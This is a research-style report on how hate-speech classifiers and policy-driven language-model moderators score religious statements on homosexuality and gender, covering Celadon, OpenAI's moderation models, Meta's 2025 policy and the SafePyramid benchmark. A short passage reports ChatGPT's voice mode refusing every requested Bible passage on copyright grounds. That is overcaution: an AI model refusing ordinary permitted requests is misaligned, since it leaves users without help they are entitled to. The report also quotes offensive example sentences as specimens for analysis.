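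| 1 | Implies a biased belief or suggests violence indirectly |
| 2 | Clearly expresses a biased belief, but without much aggression or any effort to spread it |
| 3 | Openly promotes hatred, exclusion or superiority, calls for violence, or presents stereotypes persuasively |

A text with a total score of 3 or less stays as it is, unless all 3 points come from one dimension. A language model adds a content warning to those exceptions and to texts with a total of 4 to 6. Texts with a total of 7 or more go to a language model for closer scrutiny and possible rewriting.

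If "Homosexual acts are sinful" (S1) scored 2 for gender and sexuality and 0 for everything else, it would stay as it is. A sermon urging listeners to accept the same teaching might score 3, because it tries to spread the belief, and would then get a warning. Leviticus 20:13 (S6) could score 3 for gender and sexuality and 3 for violence, and the total of 6 would also lead to a warning. One more point, perhaps for religion, would make the verse a candidate for rewriting. Unlike a warning, a rewrite would no longer give historians the actual text of Leviticus.

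The published human annotations suggest that statements about women's roles could score high. Annotators gave the top score for gender bias, 3, to a newspaper column that advised women to stay slender by touching their toes, jumping rope and playing sports. They said it promoted traditional gender roles and implied that women's value depended on their appearance. By that standard, "Wives, submit to your husbands" (S5) would probably also get a 3, since it states a traditional role much more directly.

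The same annotators gave only 1 for gender bias to a report about a man who struck his bride on their honeymoon to show that he "wore the trousers". They reasoned that because the bride told the story in a divorce court, the violence was implied to be wrong. That makes sense for a scale that measures what a text promotes, and it could help a historian who quotes Leviticus 20:13. It is still odd that exercise advice got the score meant for the worst material.

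The researchers used these human annotations, which covered only 15 passages, to refine instructions for the language model Llama 3.1, which then labelled two million passages. They trained Celadon on about 640,000 of those labels. On passages held back for testing, Celadon's weighted accuracy, which compensates for the large number of harmless texts, was between 0.70 and 0.75 on every dimension. These scores measure how well Celadon reproduces Llama's labels, not how often people would agree with it.

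The labels also depended on the language model. Claude 3 Haiku often gave a 3 where people had given a lower score, and GPT-3.5 tended to give scores that were too low. Llama 3.1's scores were closest to those of the human annotators, so the researchers chose it.

Arnett and colleagues don't give a Celadon score for the Deuteronomy passage. Celadon was trained on old books, so it should handle "thou shalt" better, but it could still flag the passage for religious bias. In their explanations, the annotators count promoting religious superiority as religious bias, and the passage calls the Israelites "a holy people" while letting foreigners have meat that the Israelites may not eat. Books also had the highest religious bias scores in the collection, which the researchers think may be because they contained more religious material. If so, ordinary doctrine may account for some of those scores.

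### Sermons, catechisms, the Quran and hadith

Searches that covered work from 2025 and 2026 found no published toxicity or hate-speech scores for the Quran or for sermons, including Friday sermons at mosques. Less thorough searches found none for catechisms or for hadith, the reports of what Muhammad said and did. Some scores may exist in the appendix of a paper on another topic, as the Deuteronomy score does.

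Part of the reason is that language researchers mostly use scripture as text for translation and similar tasks. Among the papers Hutchinson examined, only four of the 88 that mentioned the Bible analyzed it as literature, and 73% of the 64 that mentioned the Koran were mainly about machine translation.

Several studies measure emotional tone, which is easy to confuse with toxicity. In *Comparative Analysis of Religious Texts*, Nandan, Godbole and colleagues (2025) scored verses from English translations of the Bible, the Quran and the Bhagavad Gita with VADER, a program that rates individual words from -4 to +4 and combines the ratings into a score between -1 and 1. The Gita had a higher share of positive verses, and the other two had more neutral verses. The researchers warn that the scores reflect positive and negative words regardless of context. In *Sentiment and Tone Analysis of the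 Holy Qur’an*, Rafiei and Khadangi used newer language models to study the tone of its verses.

Logos' *Sermon Tone Analysis* gives one sermon 0.83 for joy and 0.06 for anger. These tone scores don't show whether a sermon teaches S1, because a preacher can teach it joyfully or be angry about something else, such as greed.

The closest work on Islamic preaching is *Nuanced text analysis at scale* (Guhl, 2022), from ISD, an organisation that studies extremism. ISD researchers scored 3.5 million pieces of English, German and Arabic content from Salafism, a reformist branch of Sunni Islam. Experts rated words common in Salafi writing from 0 to 4, and a program used those ratings to score each post from 0 to 100. The researchers wanted to separate violent or supremacist posts from conservative religious guidance, which Guhl argues liberal societies should permit.

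That aim suits religious statements better than a general toxicity score does, and readers can inspect the word ratings. But Guhl's article gives no scores for individual posts or for teachings on homosexuality. Posts refuting toxic views can also get high scores, as he acknowledges, because a scholar has to use a hateful term to explain why it is wrong.

Arabic classifiers have made mistakes with religious language in tweets. *Arabic Offensive Language on Twitter* (2020) examined 36 false positives from one part of its data. Some were idioms, such as a saying that a person who doesn't fast in Ramadan has lost their faith. Others were quotations, such as a description of what people say when they swear. A Friday sermon could easily trigger both errors, because preachers often reproach and quote people.

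A classifier trained on Arabic tweets about religion probably wouldn't label a text hateful just for mentioning God. *Exploratory Arabic Offensive Language Dataset Analysis* (2021) found that "God" was the most common word in both the hateful and the non-hateful tweets in a collection of 6,137 about religion. The word for "Jews" is more likely to affect a score. *Hateful People or Hateful Bots?* (2019) reports that a tweet containing it had a 60% chance of being hateful, compared with almost 50% for tweets about religion in general. Several Quran verses mention Jews, but nobody seems to have measured whether that raises the verses' scores.

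Other researchers have already collected the quotations that such a measurement would need. *The Prophet said so!* (Fawzi, Ross and Magdy, 2024) gathered about 300,000 tweets containing hadith to study which hadith people share. *God says we are right!* (Fawzi, Ross and Magdy, 2026) searched 124 million tweets from state-backed propaganda accounts for quotations from the Quran and hadith. One account posted a verse about God's victory being near with a Sudanese flag and a revolutionary slogan, so a classifier given only the verse would have missed the political message.

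Chatbot refusals are a different kind of evidence from classifier scores. A viral video appeared to show ChatGPT refusing to read Genesis 2. But in a Christian Post test republished by Beliefnet (2026), ChatGPT's voice mode refused every Bible passage, citing copyright, unless the user asked for the King James Version. Nobody has shown that a hate-speech classifier caused the refusal.

### What else could raise a score

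A researcher who scores religious texts has to rule out several other explanations for a high toxicity score before attributing it to doctrine. The most obvious is archaic wording, though comment datasets contain some of it because people quote the King James Bible online. *Like a Good Nearest Neighbor* (2023) prints a comment that quotes Luke 1:42, with "spake" and "thy womb", in an argument about Mary's age at marriage. Its reference label is "not toxic", even though the comment begins with "Wtf". The example shows that a comment quoting a verse in archaic English can be labeled harmless, but it doesn't show how a classifier would score it.

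The problem is different in Arabic. The hadith study by Fawzi and colleagues cites the view that Classical Arabic is still part of modern formal Arabic, while older forms of English differ a lot from today's. But Arabic tweets are mostly in dialect. *SalamNET at SemEval-2020 Task12* (2020) concludes that formal Arabic is underrepresented in its Twitter data and that this hurts accuracy. A Friday sermon in formal Arabic could therefore differ from a classifier's training data even though its language isn't archaic.

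Unfamiliar language doesn't always raise scores. All of SalamNET's deep learning models missed the same 390 offensive tweets, many in Egyptian dialect, but they wrongly flagged only 11 harmless ones. A classifier could miss a hateful sermon because its language is unfamiliar, which is also why a harmless Bible passage gets flagged.

Vocabulary can mislead a classifier even in plain modern English. In *False positive*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports that the company's moderation system flagged "Is elimination the easiest method here?", a question about solving equations, for violence and self-harm. This is only one user's report, but scripture could cause similar errors because it often uses words such as "smite", "blood" and "destroy". The King James Bible also uses "ass" where modern versions use "donkey".

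Translations of the same verse can differ in whether they use an identity term. The New Living Translation of Leviticus 18:22 begins "Do not practice homosexuality", while the King James and New International versions don't use that word. The three versions teach much the same thing, so if a classifier scored the New Living version higher, the identity term would be a likely cause.

Scores can also differ between languages, as they did for the German tweets and their English translations. Translating everything into English first doesn't fully solve this, because translation software may add an offensive word that isn't in the original. *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (2022) used lists of toxic words to detect such additions, and people then checked whether each detected word was toxic in its sentence. In five languages, fewer than 1% of the detections were false alarms,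 but other languages had high false-alarm rates.

### How length affects a sermon's result

A sermon is far too long for many classifiers to process at once, so a researcher would probably cut it into passages. If each harmless passage has a probability r of being flagged, and the flags are independent, the chance of at least one flag in n passages is:

1 - (1 - r)ⁿ

If a classifier flags 5% of harmless passages, a harmless sermon cut into 40 passages has a 1 - 0.95⁴⁰ = 87% chance of at least one flag, and would get two on average.

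The 5% is an assumption, but the published error rates below suggest a possible range, although none comes from sermons. Hasan found in *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias in Toxicity Classification for Muslim Identity Contexts* that a classifier trained on Jigsaw data wrongly flagged 2.73% of harmless Muslim-related comments, ten times the rate for other content. Giving some training examples more weight reduced this to 0.15%. *Safety-Flag* (2026) reports a much higher average, 32.9%, for general-purpose language models acting as moderators, though models built for moderation did better.

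| False positive rate per passage | Basis | Chance of at least one flag in 40 passages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | Hasan, after reweighting | 6% |
| 2.73% | Hasan, before reweighting | 67% |
| 5% | Assumed | 87% |
| 32.9% | *Safety-Flag*, general-purpose models | Over 99.9% |

Passages from the same sermon aren't independent, because they share a speaker, a subject and a style. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 1% of passages in nine sermons out of ten and 41% in the tenth, perhaps because its preacher constantly quotes the King James Bible. The overall rate is still 5%, but the chance that a randomly chosen sermon gets at least one flag falls to about 40%. The 87% figure is therefore probably too high, by an unknown amount.

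Differences in sermon length also make comparisons between churches unfair. Pew Research Center analysed nearly 50,000 American sermons and found that their length differed between major Christian traditions. If each passage independently has a 5% chance of being flagged, a sermon of 20 passages has a 64% chance of at least one flag and a sermon of 80 passages has a 98% chance. A researcher who counted flagged sermons could easily conclude that the church with longer sermons was more hateful. Reporting the share of passages flagged would avoid this mistake.

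Splitting a catechism into excerpts can again separate the condemnation in paragraph 2357 from the call for respect in 2358. A careful researcher would score the paragraphs separately and together, and report both results.

### A test that could separate the causes

Scripture is unusually well suited to a controlled test because its many translations share verse numbers. A researcher could score Leviticus 18:22 in old and modern English translations, then do the same for verses on other subjects.

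The comparison verses should differ from the target in as few ways as possible. These pairs would work in most English translations:

| Verse to test | Comparison verse | What the two share |
|---|---|---|
| Leviticus 18:22, sex between men | Leviticus 18:20, adultery | A ban on a sexual act, from the same chapter |
| Leviticus 18:22 | Proverbs 11:1, dishonest scales | The word "abomination" in the King James Version |
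| Leviticus 20:13, death for sex between men | Leviticus 20:10, death for adultery | The death penalty |
| Leviticus 20:13 | Exodus 35:2, death for working on the Sabbath | The death penalty, without sex |
| Ephesians 5:22, wives submitting to husbands | Ephesians 6:1, children obeying parents | A command to accept authority at home |

The modern versions matter most, because archaic wording could push every score so close to 1 that the effect of the teaching disappears. Suppose a food law in modern English has log-odds of toxicity of -2, that archaic wording adds 6, and that the subject of Leviticus 18:22 adds 2. These numbers are invented, and they give the following scores:

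| | Modern English | Old English |
|---|---|---|
| Food law | 0.12 | 0.98 |
| Leviticus 18:22 | 0.50 | 0.998 |
| Difference | 0.38 | 0.02 |

The subject matter changes the log-odds by the same amount in both columns, but a researcher who tested only the old translation would hardly notice the effect. If both verses instead scored equally low in modern English, archaic wording would better explain a high score in the King James Version.

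Small changes in wording can move a score, so the researcher would need many verses, several translations of each, and passages of similar length. The researcher should also separate modern translations that add "homosexuality" from those that don't. Otherwise, the effect of the identity term would look like an effect of modern English.

The test should also cover several classifiers. In *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech*, from the Annenberg School for Communication, Fasching and Lelkes ran 1.3 million sentences through seven systems and found that the results for statements about Christians varied widely. They could control the wording because a program generated the sentences. Researchers have less control over the wording when they use scripture, but scripture is something people actually post.

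The same design would work for English translations of the Quran, since some translators imitated the King James style and others wrote in modern prose. Hadith might suit it even better. Fawzi and colleagues explain that Muslims may paraphrase hadith, and that about 30,000 authentic ones exist in hundreds of thousands of variants, so a researcher could compare many existing wordings of the same teaching.

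## Language models that apply a written policy

Many newer moderation systems are language models that classify a text by following a written prompt. If a church or an LGBTQ+ group persuaded a website that its system was wrong about "Homosexual acts are sinful" (S1), the site could edit the prompt. A trained classifier can't take instructions, so the site would have to collect new labels and retrain it, or move the threshold and change the result for thousands of unrelated comments. *xList-Hate* (2026) says that using language models reduces the need for labelled data and makes better use of context, but warns that different models often disagree markedly about the same content.

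A written policy makes it easier to argue about how religious statements are labeled, because people on both sides can read it and propose different wording. The new wording may not change the labels if the model doesn't follow it closely.

### Fixed categories and custom policies

Some recent systems still have fixed categories. OpenAI's free moderation service uses a model called omni-moderation. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), the model's hate category covers content that "expresses, incites, or promotes hate" over any of eight traits, including religion, sexual orientation and gender. The definition mentions religion only as a trait that people may be hated for, and doesn't mention religious teaching. It also doesn't explicitly mention gender identity.

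The definition depends on the word "hate", which OpenAI leaves undefined, so it can't settle by itself whether S1 or "Being gay is a sin" (S2) counts as hateful. The training data are a better clue. To reduce bias in an earlier version, OpenAI wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish/foolish/narrow-minded". It filled the blank with a demographic group to make hateful examples and with an object, such as a "black blanket", to make safe ones. Adding 69,000 of these sentences improved that version's average score for detecting hate from 0.417 to 0.551, where 1 is perfect. But a model trained on them also learns that a short negative statement about a group is hateful, however mild the adjective. "Gay people are sinful" has this form, and S2 is close to it.

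Leviticus 20:13 (S6) could trigger a flag under the violence category, which covers content that "depicts death, violence, or physical injury". The verse is about an execution, so it might qualify whether or not it is hateful.

OpenAI tells customers in its developer guide to treat the scores as signals for their own policy rather than as automatic decisions to block. A religious website could therefore ignore low hate scores. But it couldn't tell the model to distinguish condemning acts from condemning people, and it might have to recalibrate its cut-off whenever OpenAI upgraded the model.

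Llama Guard, a family of moderation models from Meta, is also closer to the fixed type. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* describes it as "prebaked", with built-in definitions of unsafe content, and *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) groups it with models that have predefined categories.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, has no built-in definition of hate. Whoever runs it supplies a policy, which should contain instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and doesn't violate it, and four to six short borderline examples. The model returns a label and, on request, the rule it applied and a reason. Zhang and colleagues name DynaGuard, FlexGuard and GSPR as other recent models that accept a custom policy. With any of these models, religious teaching is exempt only if the policy exempts it.

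OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the model for nuanced subjects and for developers who have too few examples to train a good classifier. Both conditions apply to religious statements about sexuality. OpenAI also concedes in *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still be more accurate. For S1, though, nobody has that many labels that both sides would accept.

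### Seven systems, the same hateful sentences

*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven systems on identical sentences. Two were dedicated moderation services, from OpenAI and the French company Mistral. Four were general language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. The seventh was Perspective, which was also in the audit of five commercial services.

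A program generated each hateful sentence by combining "all" or "some", one of 125 groups, a hostile phrase such as "are evil", and either no ending or one of 70 endings that ranged from mild hostility to calls for violence:

2 × 125 × 54 × 71 = 958,500 sentences

Fasching and Lelkes report 55 hostile phrases, but their total requires 54. They also generated 318,750 positive sentences and 60,000 neutral ones.

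The table shows the average scores for hateful sentences, on a scale from 0 to 1, across all seven systems. The standard deviation measures how widely the scores vary, and the interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the scores.

| Target of the sentence | Number of groups | Average score | Standard deviation | Interquartile range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual orientation | 8 | 0.822 | 0.194 | 0.250 |
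| Gender | 9 | 0.769 | 0.223 | 0.329 |
| Religion | 13 | 0.737 | 0.246 | 0.435 |

Hateful sentences about sexual orientation got the highest and most consistent scores of any category in the study. This is probably due in part to the group names used. Judging by the paper's list, five of the eight names for sexual orientation were slurs, as were six of the nine for gender, but only one of the thirteen for religion. Systems tend to agree about slurs, so the figures may overstate how consistently the systems would treat a politely worded sentence about gay people.

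The average also hides large differences between systems. For hateful sentences about Christians, the scores were:

| System | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mistral's moderation service | 0.970 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.814 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.711 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.642 |
| GPT-4o | 0.588 |
| Perspective | 0.588 |

Some of this gap comes from differences in scale. The moderation services give a confidence score that a text breaks a rule, while the general models rated severity from 1 to 10. OpenAI's service appeared to flag a text at a threshold of about 0.40, and Mistral's at about 0.629. Fasching and Lelkes also found that the general models' thresholds varied with the group mentioned in the sentence, so the disagreement affects the final yes-or-no labels as well as the scores.

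Most systems gave positive sentences without slurs an average hate score below 0.02, although Perspective and Mistral's service averaged about 0.1. Newer models may therefore be less likely than older classifiers to flag a statement such as "God made me gay and loves me" (S8) just for containing "gay".

None of the phrases that Fasching and Lelkes print calls anyone sinful or quotes scripture, and most are much cruder than S1. Systems that differ in how hateful they rate "All Christians are evil" could easily differ more on statements of doctrine.

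### Does changing the definition change the label?

Fasching and Lelkes gave the general models no definition of hate speech in the main experiment because they wanted to measure the standard each model already had. In a side experiment, they tried ten prompts, some containing specific definitions, on 1,000 potentially harmful sentences, and ran each combination of model and prompt ten times per sentence. Each model's labels hardly changed from prompt to prompt, with agreement above 0.9, but different models still disagreed with each other.

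If the model's own concept of hate speech outweighs the definition in the prompt, rewriting that definition won't do much to change how the model labels S1.

But most of the hostile phrases would be hateful under any ordinary definition, so a definition could change few of the labels. "All gay people are a plague on society" should get the same label whether the prompt mentions incitement, demeaning language or protected traits. The definition could reasonably change the label for S1, however. As far as Fasching and Lelkes describe them, none of the prompts contained an exception that would allow an otherwise hateful sentence.

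*What Types of Hate Speech Samples Do LLMs Struggle With?* suggests that the definition of hate speech given to a model can affect its labels for individual sentences more than its overall score. The study tested two small language models on an extended version of HateCheck, using seven definitions taken from platform policies, law and theory. Overall performance stayed fairly stable, but the models made substantially different errors under different definitions. Some errors persisted under every definition, and context-dependent sentences remained difficult. A developer who checks only overall accuracy could therefore miss a change in how the model labels religious statements.

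### A policy with and without a religious exception

Suppose a website gives a model this policy: "Flag content that demeans people because of their sexual orientation or calls for violence against them." The website then considers adding an exception: "Do not flag statements of religious doctrine." The table shows how the policy applies to three of the specimen statements with and without the exception. The entries are interpretations of the wording, not model outputs.

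| | Without the exception | With the exception |
|---|---|---|
| S1 "Homosexual acts are sinful" | Unclear: the sentence condemns acts, and the policy protects people | Allow |
| S2 "Being gay is a sin" | Flag, if calling a trait sinful demeans the people who have it | Unclear: some churches that teach S1 reject S2 |
| S6 Leviticus 20:13, quoted alone | Unclear: quoting a penalty isn't necessarily calling for it | Unclear: the verse is scripture, but quoting it may also be a call for violence |

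The exception settles S1, which is presumably why a website would add it. It makes S2 harder, because the model now has to decide whether the statement is doctrine. The catechism (S4) condemns homosexual acts and calls the inclination disordered, but it doesn't call being gay a sin, though some preachers do. If the model accepts anything a speaker presents as doctrine, people can protect an insult by adding "God says". If it accepts only recognised teachings, somebody has to choose which churches, mosques and synagogues count.

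The problem with S6 is that two rules apply and the policy doesn't give either priority. OpenAI's user guide advises authors to specify which rule takes priority in a conflict. The website could add the sentence "Calls for violence are violations even when they express religious doctrine." A post that quotes the verse and adds "we should bring this back" would then clearly violate the policy.

The verse on its own would still be unclear. The website could presume, as proposed earlier, that a bare quotation is acceptable unless someone aims it at people or endorses its penalty, but the model can apply that rule only if the website also sends it the surrounding conversation.

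OpenAI's guide also warns against words such as "generally" and "usually", and recommends sending ambiguous cases to a person. "Religious teaching is usually acceptable" would therefore be a poor exception, since it doesn't specify when such teaching is unacceptable.

The examples in a policy may matter more than its definitions. If the website lists S1 as acceptable and S2 as a violation, the policy largely settles how the model should label those two sentences. Many people would dislike the choice, but they would know the website had made it. If the website leaves S1 open, the model has to rely on whatever standard it learned in training, and some 2024 models' labels for comments were slightly closer to Democrats' labels than to Republicans'.

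### Meta's 2025 exceptions

Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy, which governs Facebook, Instagram and Threads, bans "direct attacks against people — rather than concepts or institutions" because of traits that include sexual orientation, sex, gender identity and religious affiliation. In January 2025, Meta rewrote the policy and added allowances that refer to religion. The policy allows claims of mental illness or abnormality based on gender or sexual orientation, "given political and religious discourse about transgenderism and homosexuality".

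Meta cites religious discourse as its reason for allowing users to call gay people abnormal, but the rule protects an atheist who says this as much as a preacher. Meta also allows users to argue for keeping gay people out of military, police and teaching jobs, but only "when the content is based on religious beliefs". A moderator or model applying this second rule has to work out why the speaker holds the view, which a short post may not reveal.

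Meta also bans hoping that members of a protected group will suffer physical harm "by a deity", which is relevant to sermons about divine punishment. "I hope God strikes gay people down" would break this rule, while "I fear that God will punish this country" probably wouldn't. The earlier YouTube comment about Jesus destroying a country may or may not break it.

Meta also gives moderators private guidance with examples, some of which journalists published in the week of the change. The table compares the public rules with the published examples.

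| | Under the public rules | Closest published example |
|---|---|---|
| S1 "Homosexual acts are sinful" | Probably allowed: it attacks a practice, which Meta restricts only where harm, intimidation or discrimination is likely to follow | "Gay people are sinners": allowed |
| S2 "Being gay is a sin" | Unclear: Meta bans insults about "sexual immorality" | "Gay people are sinners": allowed |
| S7 "God created only male and female" | Probably allowed: Meta removed its ban on denying that a group exists | "God created two genders, 'transgender' people are not a real thing": allowed |

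The example about sinners comes from the news site The Intercept (2025), which reports that the same training materials allow "Trans people are immoral" but forbid "Jewish women are slutty" as an insult about sexual immorality. The example about two genders comes from *Inside Meta's dehumanizing new speech policies for trans people*, published by the technology newsletter Platformer.

These examples are unusually direct evidence about religious statements, since "Gay people are sinners" is arguably harsher than S2. They also show that publishing a policy doesn't fully reveal how it is applied. Someone with only the public rules could reasonably remove "Gay people are sinners" as an allegation of sexual immorality, although the private examples say to leave it up. A language model given only one of the two documents could make the same mistake. Outsiders also can't easily check which models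 platforms use. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, Fasching thinks Facebook, Instagram and X don't make this clear.

In remarks quoted by The Advocate, an LGBTQ magazine, Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, gave as a reason that gender identity and immigration are frequent subjects of political debate. He argued that people should be able to say on Meta's platforms what they can say on television or in Congress.

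That is a good reason to allow S1, which expresses a belief that many voters and legislators hold, but a much weaker reason to allow "Trans people are freaks", another example Platformer published. A speaker can make the same points about law or doctrine without the insult. Kaplan's standard is also American, but Meta applies the policy in countries whose broadcasters and parliaments have different rules.

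GLAAD, an LGBTQ advocacy organisation, objects to the policy's vocabulary as well as its effects. It calls "transgenderism" a right-wing term that presents being transgender as an ideology, and "homosexuality" an outdated and pathologising word. The policy's wording could also affect how a model labels posts. A model might treat a post that uses "transgenderism" as political discourse, but treat the same claim in plainer words as an insult.

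Platformer argues that the allowances contradict Meta's own promise to remove dehumanising speech, because one permitted example calls a transgender person "it", which Meta's previous rules listed as a violation. Platformer also cites more than 2,800 hate crimes against LGBT people that the FBI recorded in 2023. Those crimes happened before the change, so they help explain why people were worried but aren't evidence of the new policy's effects. Alex Schultz, Meta's most senior gay executive, suggested in an internal post that seeing abuse of gay friends and relatives could increase support for LGBTQ rights, but Platformer reports no evidence for that prediction.

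Meta could have protected S1 and S7 with a narrower exception that allowed claims about morality or the nature of sex but still banned insults such as "freaks" and "it". The broader rule's main advantage is that it spares moderators from having to separate sincere doctrine from contempt, but it does so by allowing much of the contempt.

### How well models follow exceptions

Zhang and colleagues tested whether models can apply exceptions. Their benchmark, SafePyramid, contains 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot in ten areas, including discrimination, privacy and fraud. Each conversation comes with three policies, and the model has to list every rule the conversation violates.

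The first policy has about 16 rules that apply separately. The second has about 29, including exceptions that can waive another rule and conditions that can make one stricter. The third has a similar structure but uses invented terms, so that the model can't rely on what it already knows. The table shows how often each model produced exactly the right list. In the last two rows, the model judged one rule at a time and was given the relevant parts of the policy.

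| Model | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented terminology |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

The scores look low partly because a single mistake makes the whole list wrong. GPT-5.5 got all 16 rules right 54% of the time, which would take about 96% accuracy per rule if its errors were independent. At that accuracy, it would get all 29 rules right about 33% of the time, close to the 35.3% it achieved. The longer policy could therefore explain GPT-5.5's whole decline between the first two columns, even if exceptions were no harder for it than other rules.

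The same calculation predicts about 18% for gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, but the model scored only 2.0%. Exceptions and conditions evidently lowered its score far more than the extra length can explain. Its score rose to 42.3% when it judged one rule at a time. A website that uses this model on religious statements would probably get better results by sending it one rule with its exception instead of a complete moderation policy.

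OpenAI says in its user guide that gpt-oss-safeguard can handle a policy of about 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but that early tests suggest 400 to 600 is best. Meta's published policy is well over a thousand words long, so anyone using it would have to shorten it to reach that length, and a clause about religious beliefs would be easy to cut.

OpenAI tested its gpt-oss-safeguard models by giving them multiple policies at once and counting an answer as correct only if the labels for every policy were right. The larger model was correct 46.3% of the time, the smaller one 43.6%, and the company's internal model 52.2%.

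For religious statements, the kinds of mistakes that Zhang and colleagues describe matter more than the totals. Models often applied an exception because one phrase seemed to match it, and overlooked context that ruled it out. If a policy had an exception for religious statements, "As a Christian, I think gay people are vermin" might pass because it begins like a statement of belief. Models also sometimes treated a claim as the speaker's own when the speaker had denied it or attributed it to someone else. "My pastor told me that being gay is a sin, and he was wrong" could get the label meant for the pastor's claim.

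Models did better on policies with exceptions when given more computation. Longer reasoning raised GPT-5.5's average score for near-complete lists by 5.5 percentage points. On a smaller set of cases, running Claude Opus 4.7 inside Claude Code, software that lets it work through a task in steps, raised its share of perfect lists from 33.3% to 41.1%. Newer models may do better.

SafePyramid has no human baseline, so the scores don't show whether trained moderators would be more accurate. Other language models wrote the policies and voted on the correct labels. Human experts who checked a random sample agreed with the labels more than 90% of the time, and SafePyramid leaves out the cases they disputed or found ambiguous. That is sensible for a benchmark, but it would exclude cases like S1. The main scores also average over all ten areas, so they can't show how accurately a model would apply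 an exception for religious teaching on sexuality.

A model that explains its labels should at least make such errors easier to find. If gpt-oss-safeguard cites the religious exception when it allows the comment about vermin, a moderator can see what went wrong. However, OpenAI cautions that the model's reasoning can contain invented material and may not reflect the policy it was given, so a plausible explanation is not enough to show that the model applied the exception correctly.

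OpenAI says that policy-based models are slow and expensive to run on everything people post, so it uses smaller classifiers to choose which texts its internal model examines. If a website did the same, the policy-based model could correct a small classifier that wrongly selected S8, but it would never check a post quoting Leviticus 20:13 that the small classifier had missed.
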